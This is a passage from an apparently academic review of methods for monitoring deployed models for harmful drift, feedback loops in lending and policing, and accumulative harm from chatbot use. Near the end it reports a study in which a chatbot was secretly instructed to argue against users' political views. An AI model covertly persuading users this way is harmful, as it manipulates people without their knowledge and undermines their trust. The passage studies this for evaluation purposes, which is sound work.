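This puts U at about 11%. With a tolerance of 3 points, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the running risk passes about 14%. Hoeffding's inequality is crude because it does not account for how rare errors are. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong decisions adds only 1.3 points, which would lower the alarm threshold to about 12.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that bounds that adapt to the variability of the losses were much tighter.

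The lower bound needs a margin too. Suppose the office checks 200 decisions a month after launch and uses the wasteful remedy, dividing its 2.5% among all future months, with less for each later month. After ten months the margin is 4.7 points, so with the line at 14%, the alarm would sound only once the average error rate reached 18.7%, more than double the baseline. The newer bounds account for the overlap between samples, which makes this wait shorter but doesn't eliminate it.

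Because the test tracks losses, it does not raise an alarm when a change in conditions is harmless. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently raise the model's error rate by the 10 points they had set as the tolerance. Shifting the digits within the frame did, although a human reader would arguably find it the mildest of the three distortions.

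Checking decisions by hand is expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most of the cases and a few true labels to correct for its errors. Suppose the second model labels 12% of a chatbot's 1,500 answers as wrong. People then check another 100 answers and find 15% wrong, but the second model labels only 11% of those 100 as wrong. It is understating errors by about 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, though a bad one saves little time.

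In their experiments, 1 case in 16 had a true label. They made the images going into a classifier gradually noisier until its risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. The original test raised an alarm at about step 800 and the new one at about step 760. They also gave a language model harder questions from step 200. Its risk passed the limit at step 280, and the original test raised an alarm at about step 530 and the new one at about step 500. The average alarm time varied with the choice of second model, from about step 450 for GPT-4.1 to 509 for a small open model.

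These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most organisations would accept. A stricter setting would delay the alarm further. Even with the new method, the language model answered about 3,500 questions after passing the limit and before the alarm at step 500.

### When an average hides a severe episode

Both tests track the average since deployment, which can conceal a short period of serious harm. Suppose the welfare office handles 1,000 cases a month and makes errors in 8% of them for 22 months. Then a faulty database update raises the error rate to 30% for two months. The average over the whole period is

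(22 × 8% + 2 × 30%) / 24 ≈ 9.8%

This is far below 14%, so there is no alarm, although 440 more people than usual received a wrong decision in those two months.

The outcome also depends on when the episode happens. If the two bad months end in month m, the average at that point is 8 + 44/m per cent. This is 30% for an episode in the first two months and just over 14% for one that ends in month seven. If the episode ends any later, the average never reaches the line. The same harm to the same number of people could therefore trigger an alarm soon after launch but go unnoticed a year later.

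Zhang and colleagues use the running average because they want to detect lasting deterioration. That makes sense when an alarm leads to expensive retraining, but less sense when the harm is irreversible, because the system's earlier good record doesn't help a family evicted during the two bad months.

The obvious remedy is to average only recent cases. A two-month window would show the full 30%, while a twelve-month window would show 11.7%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) compares such windows with exponential fading, which gives older results less and less weight. If each month's results lose half their weight every month, the average at the end of the episode is 24.5%. If they lose a tenth, it is 12.5%. Fading gives a smoother series, whereas a windowed average can jump suddenly when an old episode drops out of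 the window.

Short windows contain few cases. If the office checks 100 decisions a month, a two-month window has 200. Hoeffding's margin is then about 10 points, and the lower bound of 20% is still well above the line. For a group with only 20 checked decisions a month, the margin is 21 points and the lower bound falls below 9%, so the office would miss the same episode. Some measures may also be undefined in a short window, as sensitivity for pneumonia is in a month when no patient in the group develops it. Prati and de Faria warn that monitoring software often fills the gap with 0% or 100%, which looks like a sudden collapse or a perfect score.

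Starting a new window each month amounts to starting a new test each month, so the 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm no longer holds, though there is still a limit on how often false alarms occur on average. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, restarts a test every month on US mortgage data and shows that, at the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. That allows about six false alarms over ten years, which an organisation may consider acceptable if the test catches a two-month episode.

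*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the risk at each moment instead of its average. The method works like a series of bets against the system. An evaluator starts with 1 unit of money and stakes part of it on each decision being wrong, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly at the permitted limit. With a limit of 10%, a suitable stake multiplies the money by 2.8 after each error and by 0.8 after each correct decision. The alarm is triggered when the money reaches 10 units, which has at most a 10% chance of ever happening if the error rate stays within the limit. At an error rate of 30%, the alarm would typically come after 15 to 20 cases.

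An evaluator who bets throughout a long good period loses money and has to win it back when conditions change, so the method takes longer to detect late changes. Setting the stakes from a window of recent cases helps, but it causes more false alarms when those cases are misleading. Timans and colleagues tried the method on satellite images of changing land use, with a model trained on the first 11 of 16 years. The method detected violations faster than the other methods that control false alarms, while watching the running average led to some alarms before the risk had passed the limit.

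An alarm does not show what has changed. When interest rates fall, for instance, more people pay off their mortgages early, and a model can underestimate how many will do so while still correctly identifying who is most likely to. Xu uses one test for how many loans borrowers repaid early and another for which loans they were, given that number. For a model left unchanged since 2015, the first test raised an alarm in January 2018 and the second in April 2018. If only the first test had raised an alarm, adjusting the predicted total might have been enough. The second alarm suggests that the model's scores had also become less informative.

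### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All of these tests depend on someone finding out which decisions were wrong. A bank may need weeks to confirm a fraud, and the result of a medical decision can take years to appear. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. Suppose the welfare office's error rate rises from 8% to 20% on 1 March, each error takes 90 days to discover, and the test needs two months of results. The alarm comes at the end of July. By then 600 more people than usual have received a wrong decision, and none of the methods above would have warned the office much sooner.

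*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector that received outcomes without delay raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but it never raised one when outcomes arrived a month late. The simulation lasted only slightly longer than a month, so this result partly reflects when the researchers ended it.

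Evaluators can monitor a system's inputs and scores while they wait for outcomes. Solozobov tried this on a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected drift in every trial where the inputs changed. It missed drift when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed, which no method that uses inputs alone could have detected. The welfare office would face this problem if a court ruled that a class of applicants it had been refusing was eligible after all. These applicants' forms would look the same as before the ruling, so monitoring them would not reveal that every refusal in this class was now wrong.

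In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict which cases the first is likely to get wrong. They then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach to the share of cases with high predicted errors. On US census data from different states and years, this method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model does not wrongly flag good decisions more often in use than it did in testing. The method has no similar guarantee against missing harm, and it would probably miss the court ruling too, because the second model was trained on errors made under the old rules.

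The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points to the same kind of missing information in bail and admissions decisions. If the economy recovers, defaults among the lender's existing borrowers fall, but more of the applicants it refused would have repaid. The lender then records fewer errors even though it is wrongly refusing more people.

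Prati and de Faria fill in missing outcomes with the model's own estimated probabilities until the real ones arrive. In their tests on real data, this recovered the correct sensitivity in some settings and only partly corrected precision. The method depends on those probabilities being accurate, and drift can make them inaccurate. Deliberately collecting some of the missing outcomes is more dependable. The lender could accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and the welfare office could recheck a random sample of refusals each month. Both cost money, but the welfare office's sample would also shorten the blind period, because staff can re-decide a case within days.

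### Making the loss match the harm

The guarantee in these tests applies only to the loss the evaluator chose. If every error counts as 1, a wrongful refusal counts the same as a wrongful payment. Suppose the office's 8% error rate is made up of 4% wrongful refusals and 4% wrongful payments, and a year later wrongful refusals are at 7% and wrongful payments at 1%. The test, working as designed, raises no alarm because the risk is still 8%, even though wrongful refusals have risen by three-quarters and the people refused are the ones harmed.

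A loss that counted only wrongful refusals would catch this. An even better loss might be 0 if the office corrects the mistake before the rent is due, 0.3 if the payment arrives late and 1 if the applicant loses their home. The values in between are judgements about severity that no statistical method can supply. This loss also takes much longer to observe, because an eviction may come months after the refusal. The office could run both tests, a quick one on wrongful refusals and a slower one on what happened to the applicants, and split its 5% chance of a false alarm between them.

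An average loss over all applicants can also hide a rise in one group's loss. Most statistical tests of fairness assume a fixed dataset, but *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests disparities against a tolerance as the data arrive. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) runs a separate test for each group, checking whether it is over-represented among reports from people who believe a system has harmed them. Each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm, so each test has to be stricter.

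The resulting delay grows slowly with the number of groups. In the betting version, a single test at the 5% level starts with 1 unit of money and raises an alarm at 20. With 20 groups, each test has to reach 400. Because winnings multiply, reaching 400 takes only about twice as many cases as reaching 20, and even with 400 groups an alarm would take only about three times as many. An office can therefore watch a long list of groups, including people whose records are likely to be out of date, such as those who recently changed address. The small number of cases in each group is usually a greater constraint.

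The tolerance has to come from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, as would the thresholds that most ethics measures lack. The baseline matters just as much. A test for an increase over an 8% error rate only detects deterioration, so it can run for years without an alarm while the office makes 960 wrong decisions a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works equally well with a fixed limit. If the office decided that no more than 5% of decisions should be wrong, it would compare the lower bound with 5% instead, and a system with an 8% error rate would eventually set off the alarm even if nothing around it had changed.

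## Measuring harm when a system changes the people it judges

Sometimes a system's own decisions change the people it later judges. A borrower who repays a loan usually ends up with a better credit score, one who defaults ends up with a worse score, and both may apply to the same lender again. Harm is harder to measure in this case than when drift has outside causes, because the lender's policy partly determines what its future applicants will be like.

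### What a loan does to the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of one round of this process, and much of the later research starts from it. In their model, a bank lends to applicants whose credit scores are above some threshold, and each loan then raises or lowers the borrower's score. In their experiment with real credit data, they assume that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

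75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The average change in an applicant's score is zero when p, the chance of repaying, is two-thirds. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15. By this measure the second applicant is better off without the loan, even though most people like her would repay it.

The bank uses a different cutoff. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. It therefore refuses applicants with a 70% chance, whose scores would have risen by 7.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's cutoff is always higher than the point at which loans start to help borrowers on average, because the bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under that assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average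 score. The assumption would fail for a lender that can profit even from borrowers who often default, for instance by charging high fees.

### Outcome curves, active harm and relative harm

An outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the bank accepts more people from the group, starting with the highest scorers. Suppose a group has five bands of equal size, with repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%.

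| Share of the group accepted | Repayment chance in the last band accepted | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 |

The curve rises, peaks at 40% and then falls. Liu and colleagues call a positive average change "improvement", no change "stagnation" and a negative change "active harm". For this group, active harm begins when the bank accepts more than about 65%.

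Relative harm means that the group does worse than it would have under the profit-maximising policy, even if its scores rise. A bank that breaks even at 80% accepts only the top band, which produces an average gain of 10.5 points. Accepting 60% produces a gain of only 4.5 points, so it causes relative harm but not active harm.

The curve shows how a rule meant to protect a group can hurt it. Suppose the bank accepts 70% of a second, much larger group and then has to accept both groups at the same rate. It will choose a rate close to 70%, because most of its profit comes from the larger group. At 70%, the smaller group's average score falls by 3.75 points.

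Liu and colleagues found this effect in a sample of about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. Equal acceptance rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when they assumed that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, but not when they assumed ten times. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs a repayment chance of about 91% to break even. It therefore lends cautiously to white applicants too, and matching their acceptance rate involves fewer risky loans.

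They also tested equality of opportunity, which requires the bank to accept the same share of those who would repay in each group. This rule caused no active harm in either version of the experiment, but it can in other circumstances, and it can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. Neither rule is better in general. Both are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group, because it was then lending that group too little.

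The model leaves out most of what happens to people the bank refuses. It assumes that a refusal doesn't affect their scores, so refusing a whole group would cause stagnation at worst, though it would still do relative harm if some lending were profitable. Liu and colleagues point out that wrongful refusals should still appear as a growing gap between groups. A credit score is also a narrow measure of well-being, since someone refused a loan for a car she needs to get to work may lose her job with no change in her score.

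### Testing each policy on the population it produces

Liu and colleagues stop once the scores have changed. If the bank keeps its policy for another year, it will apply that policy to the changed scores, and its profits and acceptance rates will change as well. Performative prediction, a framework introduced by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, builds this into the way evaluators test a model. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the framework keeps the usual way of scoring a model but lets the chosen model influence the data:

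- ordinary test: average loss of policy θ on a fixed population D
- performative test: average loss of policy θ on D(θ), the population that θ produces

Two policies that an ordinary test compares on the same people may therefore face quite different people in a performative test.

A policy can make good predictions on the new population and still cause harm. Suppose a lender charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and higher payments cause defaults. If it predicts that 10% of a group will default, it offers cheap loans and 10% default, but if it predicts 30%, it charges more and 30% default. Both predictions are accurate, but the second leaves three times as many people in default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible however predictions affect events, and shows that such predictions are often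 undesirable.

### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine whether the commonly assumed trade-off between a lender's profit and fairness still holds once each policy has changed the population. They compare lending policies that give fairness a weight from 0 (only the lender's loss counts) to 1 (only fairness counts). On data from before the launch, each gain in fairness increases the lender's loss. They then test every policy on the population it produces. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

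Whether this happens depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is five-sixths, or about 83%, so lending to an applicant at that point earns nothing on average. But if she repays, her score rises, and her chance of repaying a second loan might be 90%. That loan would earn the lender an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Accepting her is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 units more in the next round than refusing her.

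Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if such people from the disadvantaged group end up costing the lender less after being accepted than after being refused, some fairer policy dominates every policy that gives fairness a low weight. This result applies to what they call Rawlsian fairness, which means reducing the burden on whichever group is worse off. Under egalitarian fairness, which aims to narrow the gap between groups, a lender can also become fairer by refusing more people from the advantaged group. The result then also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

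A lender that took next year's profit into account would lower its threshold even if it didn't care about fairness. The less fair policy is worse for everyone because the lender chose it using data in which nobody changes.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 500,000 applicants using the 2003 credit data. Borrowers lost 150 points if they defaulted, applicants lost 50 if they were refused, and the gain from repaying varied. Under Rawlsian fairness, the threshold for white applicants stayed the same, while the threshold for Black applicants was much lower at the lowest non-dominated fairness weight.

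| Points gained on repayment | Fairness weights dominated by a fairer policy | Threshold score for Black applicants at the lowest weight not dominated |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620, down from 655 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580, down from 655 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550, down from 655 |

Under egalitarian fairness with a gain of 75 points, by contrast, the lender did best when it put no weight on fairness. At a weight near 0.4, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to about 700. White applicants are the majority, so the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants.

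### When the lender gains because applicants get worse

Valdrighi and colleagues also give an example in which the lender's results improve because its applicants are worse off. This happens when the lender measures success by accuracy, so that refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a 45% chance of repaying, and the lender refuses them all. It makes 45 errors, and if nothing changes it will make 45 more next year. Now suppose it accepts them instead. In the first year 55 default, and their chance of repaying a future loan falls to 15%. The 45 who repaid are no more likely to repay than before. The next year, the lender refuses the 55 and accepts the 45:

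55 × 0.15 + 45 × 0.55 = 33

The lender now makes 33 errors instead of 45 because most of its applicants have become so unlikely to repay that refusing them is usually correct. In simulations where scores could only fall, Valdrighi and colleagues found the same pattern among Black applicants. As the fairness weight rose, these applicants' average chance of repaying fell and the lender's accuracy improved. This false improvement disappeared when they measured the lender's profits and losses on its loans.

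Counting a lender's wrongful refusals can mislead in the same way. If refusals damage people's finances badly enough, fewer of those refused could repay a loan, so fewer refusals count as wrongful. An evaluator who sees error rates fall should check whether the people being judged are better off, using a measure not defined by the lender's decisions, such as their savings or debts.

### Predictive policing

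In other systems, feedback distorts the data without anybody changing their behaviour. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes only in places they visit, and those crimes enter the records used for the next prediction.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. One officer patrols two areas, and red balls stand for one area and black balls for the other. Each day the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes, and the ball goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in, which makes a return visit more likely.

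If crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols should split evenly, but the model does not tend towards an even split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in the first area is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first area and an 11% chance in the second, the second area is certain to get all the patrols in the long run, although a split in proportion to crime would give it only 52%.

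Residents also report crimes, and these reports don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. In the 10% and 11% example, the first area should get 48% of patrols. Their formula gives it 46% if reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and 38% if reports have a tenth of the total weight. The loop should therefore matter most for crimes that residents rarely report, such as drug use. In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated drug policing in Oakland, California, using the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product. The algorithm repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

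Ensign and colleagues propose changing the software's input data, in effect giving less weight to crimes discovered in areas that police visit often. In their model, this lets the software learn the true crime rates. The correction has to operate continuously. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, warn that a one-off fix for unfair recommendations may not last, because the feedback loop keeps running and can bring the disparity back.

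*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation of PredPol in use, by Sankin and colleagues, which found that the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A runaway loop would produce this pattern, but so would software that passed on differences present in the records from the start. It would be evidence for the loop itself if patrols became more concentrated over several years while residents' reports stayed the same.

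### Simulating fairness over time

Lending, policing and medicine need different models, but an evaluator can explore all of these models with the same procedure. In *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), the developer lists the design choices, such as the approval threshold, and the uncertain facts about the surroundings, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. For each combination, a computer simulates the system and its surroundings step by step, repeating the simulation with different random events until the average result is stable. A statistical analysis then estimates which choices and facts affect unfairness most.

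| Case | What happened to unfairness | What mattered most | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Gap in approval rates grew by 3.2% on average | Whether the lender maximised profit or equalised opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | Gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.25% to 2.9% | Type of machine-learning model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | Difference in patrols between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5% | How much crime police found outside predicted hot spots | 69% |

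In practice, a developer can ignore most of the uncertainties. In the opioid case, doctors use the score to decide how much pain relief to prescribe, and patients who get too little may visit more doctors, which raises their scores further. The researchers tried several assumptions about these visits and prescriptions, and none mattered nearly as much as the type of model. However, each factor's measured importance depends on the range of values they tried. A factor they varied only slightly will look unimportant even if it varies a lot in reality.

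In the lending case, profit-maximising lenders came out fairer in the long run than lenders that equalised opportunity. This seems to contradict Valdrighi and colleagues, but part of the difference may come from what each team measured. For lending, She and colleagues analysed the largest increase in the approval gap since the start. A lender whose gap stays at 20 points has an increase of 0, while one whose gap grows from 2 points to 8 has an increase of 6. The first lender looks better on this measure, although its gap is always larger. An evaluator should report the size of the gap as well as its growth.

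She and colleagues did not check their simulations against real systems. Doing so would mean running a system under every combination of settings, which they call "ethically questionable". Instead, they show that their results agree with earlier analyses, including Liu and colleagues' work on lending and Ensign and colleagues' work on policing. But they took some of their assumptions about how people and records respond from those same studies, so the agreement is weak evidence that the results hold in reality.

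### How much depends on the assumed response

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which people gradually stop applying if their group keeps getting refused. They compared lenders that aim for equal wealth between men and women with lenders that aim to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates. Under equal approval, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women stopped applying over time. Under equal wealth, nearly everyone received a loan, and one version closed the wealth gap while keeping two-thirds of the maximum profit.

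Their simulator assumes that a default leaves the borrower no worse off. A loan can therefore never hurt anyone, which almost guarantees that generous lending looks good. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying loses 60 points on average. If repaying still adds 75 points but defaulting subtracts none, she gains 30 on average. Lending to her is harmful under one assumption and beneficial under the other, and nothing in either model shows which assumption is right.

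Existing data often can't show whether a system changed the people it judges. Palit and colleagues point out that ordinary credit datasets record decisions under a single lending rule, with no repeated contact, so they can't show how people would respond to a different rule. A higher score after repayment could also mean either that the loan made the borrower more reliable or that it revealed she already was. Valdrighi and colleagues assume the loan made her more reliable, because in their model a higher score means a higher chance of repaying the next loan.

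Experiments could provide the missing evidence, but they can hurt the people in them. If a lender made loans to 1,000 people with a 60% chance of repaying to learn what happens to them, about 400 would default. Palit and colleagues consider it indefensible to deliberately use lending rules that one expects to fail. That seems right for rules with a high risk of harm, but less so for a small trial just below the bank's threshold. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, someone with a 75% chance of repaying gains about 19 points on average. Trials like this are most acceptable where the likely benefit is already fairly clear, so they provide the least evidence about the applicants for whom a loan is most dangerous.

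A safer option is to learn from decisions a lender has already made. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses past records that include later outcomes, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision. To estimate the effect of a new policy, the method gives more weight to past decisions that the new policy would make more often. If the old policy approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve 60%, each past approval of such an applicant counts three times. The user sets a limit on the chance that the method will return a policy with an unfair long-term effect, and the method returns no policy if the data can't support one.

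This replaces an assumed response with an observed one, but only for decisions that the old policy sometimes made. A bank with a strict cut-off, for example, has no records of loans to people below it. The guarantee also requires the world to stay the same between when the data is collected and when the new policy is used. Measuring longer-term effects means relying on older data, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement becomes less realistic as the delay grows.

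Defenders of dynamic models can reply that a static test also assumes something about how people respond, namely that they don't. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes static fairness measures as often assuming a constant environment. In Liu and colleagues' model, that assumption amounts to setting both the gain from repaying and the loss from defaulting to zero. Few people who work in lending would accept those values if they were stated openly.

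The reply is a good answer to those who reject dynamic models simply because they contain assumptions, but it doesn't show that a given dynamic model is better than a static one. Suppose applicants actually gain 75 points if they repay and lose 150 if they default, so that an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average. A static forecast of no change is wrong by 15 points. A model with the right gain but no penalty for default predicts that she will gain 45, so it is wrong by 60. A static test also makes no assumption about responses if the evaluator uses it only to describe present decisions, though treating its result as a forecast does require one.

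An evaluator can often get a useful answer without knowing exactly how scores respond to repayment and default. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gains from a loan, on average, only if the points gained by repaying are more than two-thirds of the points lost by defaulting. Liu and colleagues assume a ratio of one-half, and Valdrighi and colleagues try ratios from a quarter to one, so the answer for this applicant changes within the range that researchers consider plausible. For an applicant with a 90% chance, the ratio only has to exceed one-ninth, so lending helps her at all of those ratios. The evaluator can report the result for the 90% applicant with some confidence and concentrate on collecting evidence about the 60% applicant.

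How much effort this measurement deserves depends on the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes judging a system by how strongly its predictions can change its surroundings and how serious those changes would be. One small lender among hundreds probably has little effect on who applies for loans in a city. Applicants to a welfare office have nowhere else to go, so its refusals can change who applies, and the effects can be severe.

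She and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions of how people will respond with what happens after launch, and correcting the model where the two differ. A lender could record in advance that it expects borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying to gain 7.5 credit score points on average. A year later, it could compare their scores with those of similar applicants it had refused, ideally in a small random trial. If the borrowers had lost 10 points compared with those applicants, the lender would know that its model was wrong and that loans it had expected to help people were harming them.

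## Measuring harm that builds up through repeated use

Accumulative harm comes from many events that would each be acceptable alone, so it can't be traced to a single moment. By contrast, a default can lower a borrower's credit score by 150 points at once, and an evaluator then knows which decision to examine. As an example of accumulative harm, suppose a woman quarrels with a friend and asks a chatbot whether this shows that people can't be trusted. The chatbot sympathises and suggests a plausible reason for the friend's behaviour. Few reviewers would object to that reply. But she asks much the same question on forty evenings, gets a similar reply each time, and eventually stops calling her friend.

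Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give a similar example and call the oversight "trajectory neglect". It means underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because safety work concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Under their Trajectory Neglect Thesis, an evaluator who finds no unacceptable reply in a sample can't conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. Sampling whole conversations doesn't help if reviewers label only the final answer.

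Judging replies one at a time can miss some harms because their causes aren't properties of any single reply. Hearing a claim again can make it seem more credible. After a month of friendly conversation, people may agree to something they would have refused on the first day. Details that a user mentions in separate chats about work, health and family can reveal far more together than separately. Harm can also depend on what happens between conversations, such as whether a user who tells the system about a quarrel talks to anyone else about it.

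Li and colleagues offer their example as a possibility, not as evidence that chatbots do this to people, and they don't claim that accumulative harms are worse than catastrophes. They also point out that good advice often changes people without harming them, for example by making them more confident or less lonely, so an evaluator has to specify an adverse outcome and explain why it is adverse. If a user becomes more isolated, the chatbot may be contributing to her isolation, she may be using it because she is isolated, or both may be true. The thesis identifies a gap in the evidence, which evaluators can try to fill by following either the people or the system.

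### Following people

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. The outcomes included loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to the updated report, none of the assigned conditions significantly affected these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse.

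That last result is an association, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. Suppose half the participants start with a loneliness score of 60 and talk to the chatbot for 30 minutes a day, while the others start at 40 and talk for 10 minutes. Heavy users will be 20 points lonelier even if the chatbot affects nobody. Adjusting for starting scores would remove this difference, but it would not account for a breakup in week two that makes someone lonelier and also leads them to use the chatbot more.

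Loneliness and social chatbot use may also increase each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that questioned the same people several times. Those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The researchers accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, but a survey can't rule out every other cause.

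The null results from the four-week trial also have limits. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one at all does harm. It also had only about 330 people for each type of text or voice. A trial of that size can reliably detect a difference between two types of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. It could easily have missed smaller effects.

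### An effect that did not build up

A chatbot could covertly nudge a user's political views a little every day, and those nudges could plausibly add up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

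Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of covert persuasion on this vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may be zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

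One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it. When basic income did come up, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

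Velez and colleagues also found that participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings for persuasion were no more persuaded than the rest. This is limited evidence against accumulation because the groups differed little in exposure. Over eight weeks, the third of participants with the most expected openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. The trial shows that covert persuasion is hard to deliver in ordinary use, but it barely tested the effect of daily repetition. A company could make its chatbot raise the subject more often, though users might notice. Even with the trial's restrained instructions, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

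An effect can build up only if enough of it lasts until the next exposure. In a side experiment, the same researchers had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This shifted participants' views by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the shift (0.101) remained three weeks later.

Small differences in persistence matter a great deal over time. Suppose each week of use lowers a person's well-being by 1 point, and a share r of the accumulated loss survives until the following week. After n weeks the total loss is

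1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

| Share of the loss that survives each week | Loss after 4 weeks of use | Loss 4 weeks after stopping | Loss after a year of continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| 90% | 3.4 points | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 100% | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 52 points |

Researchers could hardly tell the last two rows apart in a four-week trial, yet after a year one loss is five times the other. The difference is much clearer if they survey people again a month after use ends. This follow-up is probably a better guide to the long run than one extra week of use would be. The calculation assumes that every week does the same damage, but the weekly damage may shrink as people get used to a chatbot or grow as they become more attached to it.

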